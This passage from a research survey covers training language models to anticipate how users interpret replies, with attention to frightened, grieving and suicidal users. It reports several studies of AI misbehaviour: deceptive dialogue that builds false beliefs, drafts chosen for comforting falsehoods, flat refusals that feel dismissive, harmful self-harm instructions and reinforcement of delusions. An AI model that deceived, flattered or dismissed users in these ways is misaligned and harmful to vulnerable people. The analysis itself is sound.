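LACIE treats belief as all or nothing, but the frightened user needs to know how likely it is that her spot is harmless. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, developed a reward that can handle this. The speaker writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward is

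log(probability that the reader gives to the true answer)

Suppose that 70% of spots like hers are harmless. A reply that leaves readers 70% sure of this scores −0.61 on average. A reply that leaves them 99% sure scores −1.39, because it scores very low whenever the spot is serious. In the earlier made-up example, "worth checking" left the calm user 81% sure that her spot was harmless and the frightened user 9% sure. Those beliefs would score −0.65 and −1.71, so this reward could show that the phrase works much worse for the frightened user.

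It could do so only if the simulated readers included frightened people. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, and LACIE's listener had similar instructions. That makes sense for trivia, where the researchers wanted to measure the effect of the wording. But the frightened user misreads the phrase because of her prior belief, so a listener without that belief can't predict her mistake.

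Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to express confidence. They sampled many paragraphs on a topic, had another model merge them into a summary with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. They then trained it with the reward, using a small trained model as the reader. When people read the results, the probabilities they gave matched the truth better than with a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were about as accurate. The improvement also appeared on science questions and biographies, though the researchers tested those only with simulated readers.

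Much of the later work drops the listener and has the model state a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward combines correctness with a penalty for misplaced confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) writes a reward of this kind as 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

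p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

This is highest, at p², when q equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time therefore gets 0.49 if it reports 70% confidence and only 0.40 if it reports 100%. It also can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, since that scores zero.

With this reward, the share of wrong answers that came with more than 50% confidence fell more than tenfold, and accuracy on reasoning problems held up. Accuracy doesn't always hold up, though. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tracked a small model on competition mathematics as it trained with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model's calibration generally kept improving, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined.

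It is better for a model to state its actual confidence than to bluff, but these methods don't check how the user interprets the number. A language model used as the listener may also interpret probability phrases differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that 19 models took 11 probability expressions to mean higher probabilities than people typically do, with the largest gap for "possible". A speaker trained with such a listener might describe a 40% risk with a phrase that people take to mean 30%.

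### Checking beliefs over a whole conversation

A user can also form a false belief gradually, from several remarks that are each defensible. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured this with what they call belief misalignment. In one of their tasks, a model tries to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house with a known list of features. Another model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature before and after the conversation. The score is

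(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's messages

Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer starts out 50% sure that it has one. The seller remarks that parking has never been a problem, which is true because the street is always empty. If this makes the buyer 80% sure there's a garage, the distance grows from 0.5 to 0.8 and the score is 0.3. If the seller never mentions parking and the buyer's belief stays at 50%, the score for that feature is zero, so this measure doesn't penalise failing to correct a mistake someone already holds.

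Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a penalty in reinforcement learning on the house task. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.11 on this measure, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version (scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Its score for the seller's task fell from 0.52 before training to 0.40. They describe this as no significant sacrifice, and results varied a lot between conversations, but a drop of that size could matter to a business that sells houses. The drop in deception was also calculated with the same automatic measure used as the penalty, and the simulated buyer had no reason to be suspicious.

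### Questions without an answer key

These methods all need a reference, such as the answer key for the trivia questions or the list of the house's features, to distinguish justified beliefs from mistaken ones. When a grieving user asks whether he could have saved his brother, or a suicidal user asks whether her family would be better off without her, some replies are better than others, but there is no such reference to compare them with.

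Training can depend less on an answer key if it compares what a model says with the model's own confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, estimate this confidence by sampling several responses and checking how well they agree. They train the model to report its confidence as a number, which a second model turns into hedges that suit the audience. This could stop a chatbot from sounding surer than it is. But their reward still includes correctness, so it still needs a key, and agreement between samples is weak evidence of the right answer to a question like the grieving user's. A model might tell him every time that he couldn't have done anything, because that is what people usually say.

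Sensitive conversations contain some facts that a developer could check, such as whether an overdose needs urgent treatment or whether a helpline is open at night. The frightened user's case suits this training even better. Nobody knows yet whether her spot is harmless, but hospitals have old scans from patients whose outcomes are now known. A developer could write replies about those scans, ask frightened and calm readers how likely they think it is that each spot is harmless, and score their beliefs with Band and colleagues' reward. The grieving user's case has no such archive, but a developer could still record what he types next.

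## Training a model to predict the user's reply

A user's next message is a convenient training target because every conversation that continues has one, and no one has to label it. It can also show how the user interpreted the last reply. If the frightened user answers "worth checking" with "So it's cancer?", the phrase clearly didn't convey what was intended.

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the user's reply before it sends its own message. Their method, CToM, uses the same model to write drafts and predict reactions, whereas the earlier reranking systems used a separate listener model. CToM predicts the words of the user's reply, while LACIE's listener judged whether to accept an answer.

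### Ask, draft or commit

In each round, the model writes a short plan and picks one of three actions. It can ask the user a question, draft a response, or commit, which submits the last draft the user saw and ends the conversation. Drafting starts a hidden loop:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It predicts, in the user's voice, what the user would say about the draft.
3. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
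4. If the reply is unsatisfied, the model writes a new draft with the earlier drafts and predictions in view, then goes back to step 2. It can revise up to three times.
5. Otherwise, the user sees the current draft.

The rules are based only on wording. A question mark or a phrase like "wrong", "still", "could you" or "instead" counts as dissatisfaction. Clear acceptance or an empty reply counts as satisfaction.

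In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a user wants a piece of writing with a section about Ultron, a Marvel villain. The model asks a question before writing, and the user tells it what tone to use. It then writes a hidden draft and predicts that the user will complain that the Ultron section is weak. The rules classify this predicted reply as unsatisfied, so the model rewrites the draft, and the user accepts the first version they see. A model without the method responded to the same request with a long draft immediately, and its user had to read three drafts and write two corrections.

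### Learning from discarded drafts

The model learns by comparing its predictions with actual replies, but the Ultron user never replied to the discarded draft. Zeng and colleagues can get the missing reply because a language model, Qwen3-32B, simulates the user during training. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user how it would have answered each discarded draft. To get these replies from a real person, they would have had to show that person every bad draft.

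For each draft, the model then minimises

−(1/n) × log π(reply | conversation, earlier drafts and predictions, this draft)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the simulated user's reply, and n is the reply's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). This prediction loss is 0.69 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives each token a probability of 0.1.

When the simulated user answers a discarded second or third draft, it also sees the earlier drafts and the model's predictions of the user's replies, which a real user would not see. If the simulated user has just read a prediction of its complaint, it might repeat that complaint, which would teach the model that its guess was right.

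A second training signal scores the whole conversation:

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

The task score runs from 0 to 1. Effort is a weighted average of three quantities, each also scaled from 0 to 1: the number of user messages (weight 0.5), their total length (0.1) and the total length of the model's visible messages, not counting hidden drafts (0.4).

The effort penalty can never exceed one point out of 100, but it can still shape behaviour because the training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores conversations relative to each other. GRPO runs four conversations about the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all four conversations solve the problem, their rewards differ only in the effort penalty, and the division scales these tiny differences up to a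 full-sized training signal.

The prediction loss gives feedback on every token of a reply, while the reward gives one number per conversation, so prediction could easily dominate the training. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues calculate the gradient of each signal, which is the change it would make to the weights, and cap the prediction gradient at half the size of the reward gradient. For example, if the reward gradient has size 1 and the prediction gradient has size 4, they multiply the prediction gradient by 1/8 to reduce its size to 0.5.

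### What prediction added

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task. The first was hard competition mathematics, scored by the percentage of problems solved. The second was writing Python functions with some requirements left unstated, scored by the percentage of automatic tests passed. The third was writing documents whose details only the user knew, scored by word overlap with a reference article.

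| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Trained on the reward, plain prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Trained on the reward, with the loop | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full CToM, with the loop and prediction loss | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The last two rows differ only in the prediction loss, since both versions use the draft, predict and revise loop. In mathematics, the loop alone accounts for about two-thirds of CToM's advantage over plain reward training. In coding, the loop without the prediction loss did slightly worse than no loop.

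None of the three gains from the prediction loss is large compared with its uncertainty. For example, the coding scores have standard errors of about three points. But when Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison without the effort penalty, the prediction loss again raised scores on all three tasks (77.2 to 82.2, 48.1 to 54.4 and 18.1 to 19.2). Scores therefore improved in all six comparisons, which is more convincing than any single gain, although the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

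The prediction loss also saved users some work. They sent 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing, with little change in mathematics.

The model got better at predicting replies. Zeng and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and actual replies by doubling the number of distinct words the two shared, dividing by the sum of their distinct word counts, and multiplying by 100.

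| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.9 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Loop without prediction loss | 14.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| Full CToM | 19.7 | 43.8 | 35.8 |

So telling a model to predict the user's reply and rewarding it for good results did little to make its predictions accurate, and the model had to learn from users' actual replies to predict them well.

Some of this improvement probably comes from learning the simulator's phrasing. In coding, the simulated user had instructions to reply "ok" whenever the program seemed right, which is easy to learn. When GPT-4o-mini scored the predictions for meaning instead of wording, full CToM still scored higher in coding, but the gap was smaller (47.1 to 30.4, compared with 43.8 to 12.8 for wording).

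### Stopping when the user seems satisfied

CToM doesn't reward the model for predicting satisfaction or penalize it for writing extra hidden drafts, so the model has no direct incentive to end the loop early. But predicted satisfaction still determines which draft the user sees, so the loop in effect searches through up to four drafts for one the model predicts the user will accept.

How well this search works depends on why users accept responses. In the mathematics tasks, the simulated user has the correct answer in its prompt. The rules classified 95.6% of its replies to wrong answers as unsatisfied, but only 19.6% of its replies to right ones. If 70% of first drafts were right and the model predicted these replies perfectly, about 98% of the first drafts that passed would be right. But someone who needs help usually has no answer to check against. If she would accept a comforting falsehood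 as readily as the truth, her predicted acceptance can't be used to tell which one she is getting.

Here is how the same rules might treat the frightened user, with made-up drafts and predictions:

| Hidden draft | Predicted reply | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "The spot is worth checking." | "Does that mean it's cancer?" | Unsatisfied |
| "Most are harmless, a few aren't, and the scan is how you find out." | "OK. How do I book it?" | Unsatisfied |
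| "It's nothing to worry about." | "Oh, thank God." | Satisfied |

The second draft gets the best possible response but fails because of a question mark, and she sees the third draft, which is false. A better listener model wouldn't help, because all three predictions could be perfectly accurate.

Zeng and colleagues built these rules from simulated replies about mathematics and writing, so it would be unfair to fault the rules for failing on other tasks. A more sensible classifier would accept the second draft, but no test of satisfaction would reliably reject the third.

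The reward could also distort the predictions. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of everything the model generated in a conversation, including the predicted replies. If predicting a complaint leads the model to make a revision that raises the task score, training will favour predicting complaints, whether or not the user would have made them. The prediction loss counteracts this by rewarding accuracy, but the cap limits its effect. A developer could check for this distortion by comparing how often predicted and actual replies express satisfaction.

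In CToM's tasks, the task score limits the damage because it depends on an answer key, a set of tests or a reference article. A developer who replaced that score with the user's approval would remove this protection.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

CToM learned about users only from simulations by Qwen3-32B. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step, and there are good reasons to doubt that the gains would fully carry over to real users.

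The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). They trained several copies of an assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare them. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a user. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards in simulation, but people preferred that assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant 58% of the time when its simulated user had first been trained on real users' messages to ChatGPT.

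CToM uses the first kind of simulator, a role-playing model, and making it larger might not fix the problem. In automatic tests, Suh and colleagues found that a larger simulator produced a better assistant if it was trained on real messages, but not if it was a role-playing model. The choice of simulator made no significant difference to mathematics or coding, where success depends mostly on solving the problem. It mattered most for creative writing, role play and editing, which are probably more like talking to a frightened person.

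Simulated users also make an assistant's task easier than real users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave all their information at the start and seldom sounded unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else without complaint, while people pushed back. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users and 82–84% with three frontier models playing the users.

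A developer can't assume that the simulator rated most similar to people will train the best assistant. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on real users' messages, scored only 62 on Zhou and colleagues' index of similarity to people, below several ordinary chatbots playing a role. Yet Suh and colleagues' successful simulator was trained in much the same way. Customer-service tasks require the simulated customer to stick to a detailed brief, which may explain UserLM-8B's low score.

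The errors also vary by user group and domain. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which covers 16 kinds of chatbot use, found that simulators miss behaviour specific to particular domains. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated patients with depression can be too cooperative and improve too quickly. A chatbot trained with such simulated patients could wrongly learn that one kind sentence is usually enough to help.

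Training with simulated users can still work. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions about a picture that a simulated user wanted. In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to recreate a photograph with the trained model's help. Its questions improved the descriptions about twice as much as the untrained model's (by 0.035 against 0.018 on a similarity scale). People also answered fewer questions per picture, 2.8 on average instead of 4.9, though the questions and answers were longer.

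The simulated user in that study only had to report facts about a picture, which a language model can do well. In Suh and colleagues' study, the simulated user had to react to what the assistant said. This may be why the first result carried over to people and the second didn't, although the two studies differ in many other ways. Predicting how someone will take bad news is entirely a matter of predicting their reaction.

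### Building better simulators

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found that it backfires to reward a simulator for replies that another model judges to be close to real ones. They trained a small Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday conversations written by people. A judge model rewarded some versions for matching the real line's meaning and information, while others were trained to make the real line as probable as possible. Two people then chose between the model's line and the real one in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

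| Training | Average log probability of the real line | Model's line preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real line | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of the real line, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A rate of 50% would mean people found the model's lines as natural as the real ones. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model became wordy and far too accommodating.

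Reasoning made the judge-trained model worse at predicting people, but it helped the model whose reasoning Gandhi and colleagues rewarded only for making the real reply more probable. This suggests that hidden reasoning about a listener is useful when training checks it against what listeners actually say. CToM's prediction loss has the right form, since it also maximises the probability of a reply, but the replies need to come from people.

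Even real replies leave out much of what users think. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label users' reactions in a large set of ChatGPT conversations. About 85% contained neither criticism nor praise. If the frightened user typed "ok thanks" and then spent the night convinced that she was dying, a model that predicted "ok thanks" would still get a perfect score.

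Two simulators from October 2026 are meant to fill this gap by generating a private thought before each message. Phan and colleagues based some of their simulator's thoughts on people's own reports of why they sent a message and how they felt about the previous answer. They also trained it to show 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as moving the goalposts or refusing to clarify. Agents that trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points when tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The average rose to 31.1 when a coaching model turned the private thoughts into advice during training. Because the test users were simulated, it's unclear how much people would notice the difference.

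The simulator built by Naous and colleagues adds a rating from 1 to 5 to each thought. The thoughts and ratings in its training data are Gemini's guesses, based on transcripts, about what users felt. Across 909 conversations that real users had rated, the simulator's ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size. Models of the same sizes that were only instructed to play a user reached 0.24 to 0.34. The improvement is modest and was measured in tutoring and document-writing conversations.

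Naous and colleagues also used the ratings as a reward for training an assistant, which did about as well as one trained with a separate judge while using less than half the computation. The efficiency will appeal to developers, but the method is a form of training on a simulated user's approval.

### A version for sensitive conversations

CToM's basic structure suits sensitive conversations because the model may catch a bad sentence before anyone reads it. The changes proposed below are based on the evidence above but have not been tested.

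**Replies from people.** People who once waited for a frightening scan result, and who consent to take part, could read draft responses and write down what they would have thought and what they would have typed. Developers should not test multiple drafts on a suicidal user to compare reactions. Clinicians could write the replies for situations too dangerous to revisit with former patients, but they would be guessing, so developers should compare their replies with real patients' replies where they can. The volunteers should also include speakers of the dialects that simulators handle worst.

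Some simulation would still be necessary, because training requires far more replies than volunteers can write, but simulated replies are hard to check properly. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), which concerns health misinformation, three doctoral students in health informatics rated whether 100 simulated conversations matched the assigned levels of health literacy and belief. Such ratings test whether a simulator follows its instructions, but they don't establish that people with those levels of literacy and belief would talk that way.

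For each draft, the model should predict what the user will believe as well as what she will type. In the earlier example, 70% of such spots are harmless. "Nothing to worry about" fails if the model predicts that it will leave her 99% sure that hers is harmless, even if it also predicts a grateful reply. The explicit sentence passes if the model predicts that it will leave her about 70% sure, even if it also predicts that she will ask a question. Volunteers could supply the training data by stating what they took each draft to mean.

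This doesn't work directly for the grieving user, whose question about his brother has no correct percentage. Clinicians could instead list the interpretations that would worry them most, such as "it was my fault" or "nobody wants to hear about this". The model would estimate how likely each draft is to produce one of these interpretations, and revise the draft if the risk is too high.

CToM learned to ask very few questions except on writing tasks. In coding, questions made up only 2.9% of its decisions, even though the user knew requirements that it didn't. It mostly showed a program and waited for corrections, and when Zeng and colleagues encouraged it to ask more, its scores fell. This strategy works well when a bad draft only wastes a minute, but it is riskier with a frightened user, because a later correction can't undo the effect of reading a badly worded sentence.

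*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that needs no extra training to decide when to ask the user a question. It simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, estimates how much better it could then do, and weighs that improvement against the drawbacks. It asks only if asking is the better option. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

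Whether a chatbot should ask how a user is feeling or just answer can depend on how much harm a badly chosen phrase would do. Say there is a 30% chance that the user is frightened, and that asking causes 1 unit of annoyance but would prevent the harm. If the phrase does 2 units of harm to a frightened user, the expected harm is 0.6, which is less than the annoyance, so the chatbot should just answer. If it does 10 units, the expected harm is 3 and the chatbot should ask. Replies alone aren't enough to determine how bad the harm is, so somebody has to make that judgement and defend it.

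CToM has answer keys and tests to catch a pleasing but wrong response. A sensitive version would need an equivalent measure of later harm, such as whether users attended follow-up appointments, what they believed a week later, or whether they hurt themselves. A user's reply arrives within minutes, but it can take weeks to find out whether she went for her scan. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) notes that research on mental health chatbots has tended to study either response quality or patient outcomes, and seldom both.

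The effort penalty should also be removed. In coding, a short conversation usually means that the program works. But a suicidal user who stops replying may feel better or may have given up on being understood, and rewarding short conversations would count both as success.

Serious harm is rare, so it is a poor reward for individual conversations and a slow way to compare chatbots. If 2% of users came to serious harm with the old version and 1% with the new one, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

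## Evidence from counselling and crisis conversations

A trial that counted serious harm would be the most direct test of whether predicting the listener makes sensitive conversations safer. Without one, the argument depends on four premises:

1. Some of the harm comes from how users take a reply, and not just from the facts or instructions in it.
2. Models can predict how users will take a reply.
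3. Making this prediction changes the wording.
4. The changed wording reduces harm.

The benefit could be small even if all four premises are partly true. Suppose that 30% of the harm comes from how users take replies, and that a model predicts half of the bad reactions. Suppose it then rewords 60% of the replies it expects users to take badly, and the new wording prevents the harm half the time. The model would prevent 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 4.5%, of the harm. These numbers are made up, and the existing studies are much better evidence of whether each premise tends to be true than of the real percentages.

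Most of the studies also test something slightly different, namely whether a model recognises that a user is in danger and then responds safely.

### When an offer of help sounds like rejection

The best evidence that wording can hurt comes from people who turned to a chatbot in a crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 such adults in the United States and interviewed 16 mental health experts. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. Some respondents said the helpline messages made them feel dismissed.

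Their reasons for choosing a chatbot may explain why. A third feared that other people would judge them, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the person they were having problems with. To someone in that position, "please talk to someone you trust" could imply that the chatbot doesn't want to hear about it either. Grice's maxims would support this inference, since a cooperative speaker who could help would presumably do so. But this explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't collect transcripts and can't tell which words the respondents were reacting to.

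The accounts show that people sometimes take a referral badly, but not how often. Ajmani and colleagues recruited respondents through the charity Mental Health America, and only four had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. People whom a chatbot harmed badly may also be the least likely to complete a 45-minute survey. Of those who responded, 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, and 60% did something constructive afterwards, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend.

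Reassurance can do harm too. One of the experts, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, warned that seeking reassurance is a common compulsion and that chatbots can reinforce it. The expert suggested telling the person that it's OK not to know. If the frightened user with the spot on her scan hears that it's "nothing to worry about", she might feel calmer for an hour and then come back to ask about another symptom.

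A flat refusal seems even more likely than a referral to sound like rejection, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tested five models on 2,044 messages, 813 of which suggested a crisis. GPT-4o-mini often responded to talk of suicide or self-harm by apologising and saying it couldn't provide the help the user needed. Such replies typically scored 3 on a five-point scale that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped design. The researchers suggest that these replies may invalidate users' experiences or discourage them from seeking help again. That seems plausible, but a language model assigned the scores, and nobody asked the people who wrote the messages.

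The same study shows that much of the harm has little to do with interpretation. The table gives the percentage of replies rated "harmful", the lowest rating.

| Model | Messages about suicide | Messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.14 | 2.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19 | 4.80 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40 | 17.51 |

Harmful replies from Grok and Llama typically opened with a brief caution and then gave dangerous instructions. Better phrasing wouldn't have made those replies safe. In other cases the model misunderstood the user. When someone who had drafted a farewell letter asked what else to do "before I'm gone", GPT-4o-mini produced a cheerful checklist for leaving a job. A listener model that predicted reactions to this checklist might have caught the mistake, but only if its predictions allowed for the possibility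 that the user wasn't talking about work.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones almost always refer people to help, and differ mainly in what they do when the person declines. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot's first reply included a referral in 99.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals.

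Either approach could go wrong with a real listener. Repeating the referral ten times might frustrate people, as it did Ajmani and colleagues' respondent. But when the scripted user said she would rather keep talking to the chatbot, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A lonely user might take this as permission to rely on the chatbot alone. The chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support more often (rank correlation −0.80).

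Referral counts alone aren't enough to tell which chatbot was safer. The Claude models seldom repeated a referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept making referrals but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the user changed the subject. A scripted user says the same thing whatever the chatbot's tone, so the experiment can't show how real people would interpret the chatbots' replies.

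### Knowing that a user is in danger

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a language model that a message is about suicide improves its reply. The study gave eight models 3,247 social media posts, each in four versions: on its own, with labels describing its content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped develop, and with both the labels and the protocol. The labels for Reddit posts named themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, while the labels for the other posts identified self-harm. A separate language model checked each reply for refusals and for 29 possible faults, including ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information and agreeing uncritically.

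The labels made models more likely to engage. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But half of the models gave worse replies, and none gave reliably better ones. For replies to the Reddit posts, the table gives the percentage with at least one fault.

| Model | Post alone | Post with labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 56.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 |
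| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 |

On a set of posts from X, labels cut the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies that ignored the person's distress from 11.9% to 6.2%, but raised the share that gave inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant support services and unnecessary advice to escalate. A user who says she feels like a burden and gets an emergency number might well conclude that she has now caused trouble.

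The clinicians' protocol worked much better. It gave models instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking for immediate danger and helping the person find support. The protocol alone significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and adding the labels raised this to all 24. With both, 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault.

These results bear on the premise that predicting a listener's reaction changes the wording, though the models received information about the user's state and not a prediction of her reaction. The information changed the wording, often for the worse unless the models were also told how to use it. The protocol may have succeeded partly because its instructions overlapped with the grader's checklist. The study doesn't test whether the new wording reduced harm, since the grader was a model and no one in distress read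 the replies.

The protocol is also an alternative to a trained listener model. Clinicians who write "acknowledge the disclosure before mentioning a helpline" have in effect predicted how a typical person in crisis will take the reply and turned that prediction into a rule. A model that predicts each user's reaction is worth training only if it improves on such rules, and Goel and colleagues' experiment has no condition that tests whether it does.

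### When kindness sounds like agreement

Delusions are a hard case for fixed rules because a sympathetic reply can sound like confirmation. Suppose a user writes, "I've stopped sleeping because I have to be ready when the message comes." The reply "going without sleep sounds exhausting" acknowledges her suffering. "It makes sense that you want to be ready" is just as kind, but she could reasonably take it to mean the message is real. Clinicians aim for the first kind of reply, which they call non-collusive empathy.

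In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could do this. They drew on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions to create 30 simulated users. Each simulated user had matched conversations with and without a delusion, at the same level of distress. There were 4,200 conversations of 16 turns, and the last four turns of each included talk of suicide, self-harm or harming others.

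When asked to assess the user's distress in those last four turns, the models rated it as moderate in 94–100% of turns without a delusion and 88–99% of turns with one. Some of them did not act on it. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the user to outside support in 37.2% of these turns without a delusion but only 8.3% with one.

Fewer than 5% of replies from the more capable commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, supported the delusion, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for the three smaller open models. The two commercial models also recommended help more often when a delusion was present. So the failure isn't inevitable, although the study covered only three kinds of delusion, none of them persecutory.

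Aquilina and colleagues tried several fixes on the four open models. When messages contained no delusion, having the model assess the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a more harmful rating to 0.36 times their previous level. When messages contained a delusion, the estimated figure was 2.69 times higher, at 0.97, which is practically no benefit. Assessing the user's delusional beliefs and then writing guidance for the reply reduced support for the delusions, but this relied on the models detecting them. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of messages that had none.

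These fixes concern the user's state, as in Goel and colleagues' experiment. None of them had the model predict what the user would believe about the message after reading its reply. That prediction seems closer to the problem, since the failures grew with the number of times the model had accepted the user's premise without challenge. Emotional validation was associated with less intervention in both kinds of conversation, so it can't explain the difference that delusions made. It is unknown whether making the prediction would help, and results from simulated users can't show what a person with a delusion would take from either reply.

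One of the study's results does cast doubt on the premise that models can predict how users take a reply. Trained raters scored some of the replies. Their agreement on whether a reply directed the user to support was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement on whether it dismissed her emotions was only 0.27. If trained raters agree so little on whether a reply is dismissive, a model can't predict with much confidence whether a given user will find it dismissive.

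### Methods for improving theory of mind

The most direct test of whether better theory of mind helps in counselling comes from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*. They took four existing methods that raise scores on written tests and tried them in conversation:

- **Foresee and Reflect** is a prompt that asks the model to consider how the situation might develop and reflect on this before answering.
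- **Perspective Taking** is a prompt that has the model work from what the person knows and perceives.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on solved theory-of-mind questions.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the model for its performance on such questions.

Gong and colleagues applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and the first three to GPT-4o, whose fine-tuning options didn't allow reinforcement learning. The training questions came from earlier work on stories, including some derived from the false-belief tests. They replaced the main character's name with "I" to suit a conversation. The fine-tuned models therefore practised answering questions about somebody's mental state but, unlike CToM, didn't practise predicting how a listener would react to their own words.

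The researchers then scored the models in simulated conversations based on two datasets. MentalChat16K covers mental health counselling, and Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC) covers emotional support more broadly. The overall score is the average of the scores for seven qualities, including listening, empathy, safety and ethics.

| Version | Llama, MentalChat16K | Llama, ESC | GPT-4o, MentalChat16K | GPT-4o, ESC |
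|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.37 | 7.45 | 7.37 | 7.36 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 7.39 | 7.50 | 7.58 | 7.54 |
| Perspective Taking | 7.49 | 7.53 | 7.58 | 7.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.36 | 7.39 | 7.40 | 7.47 |
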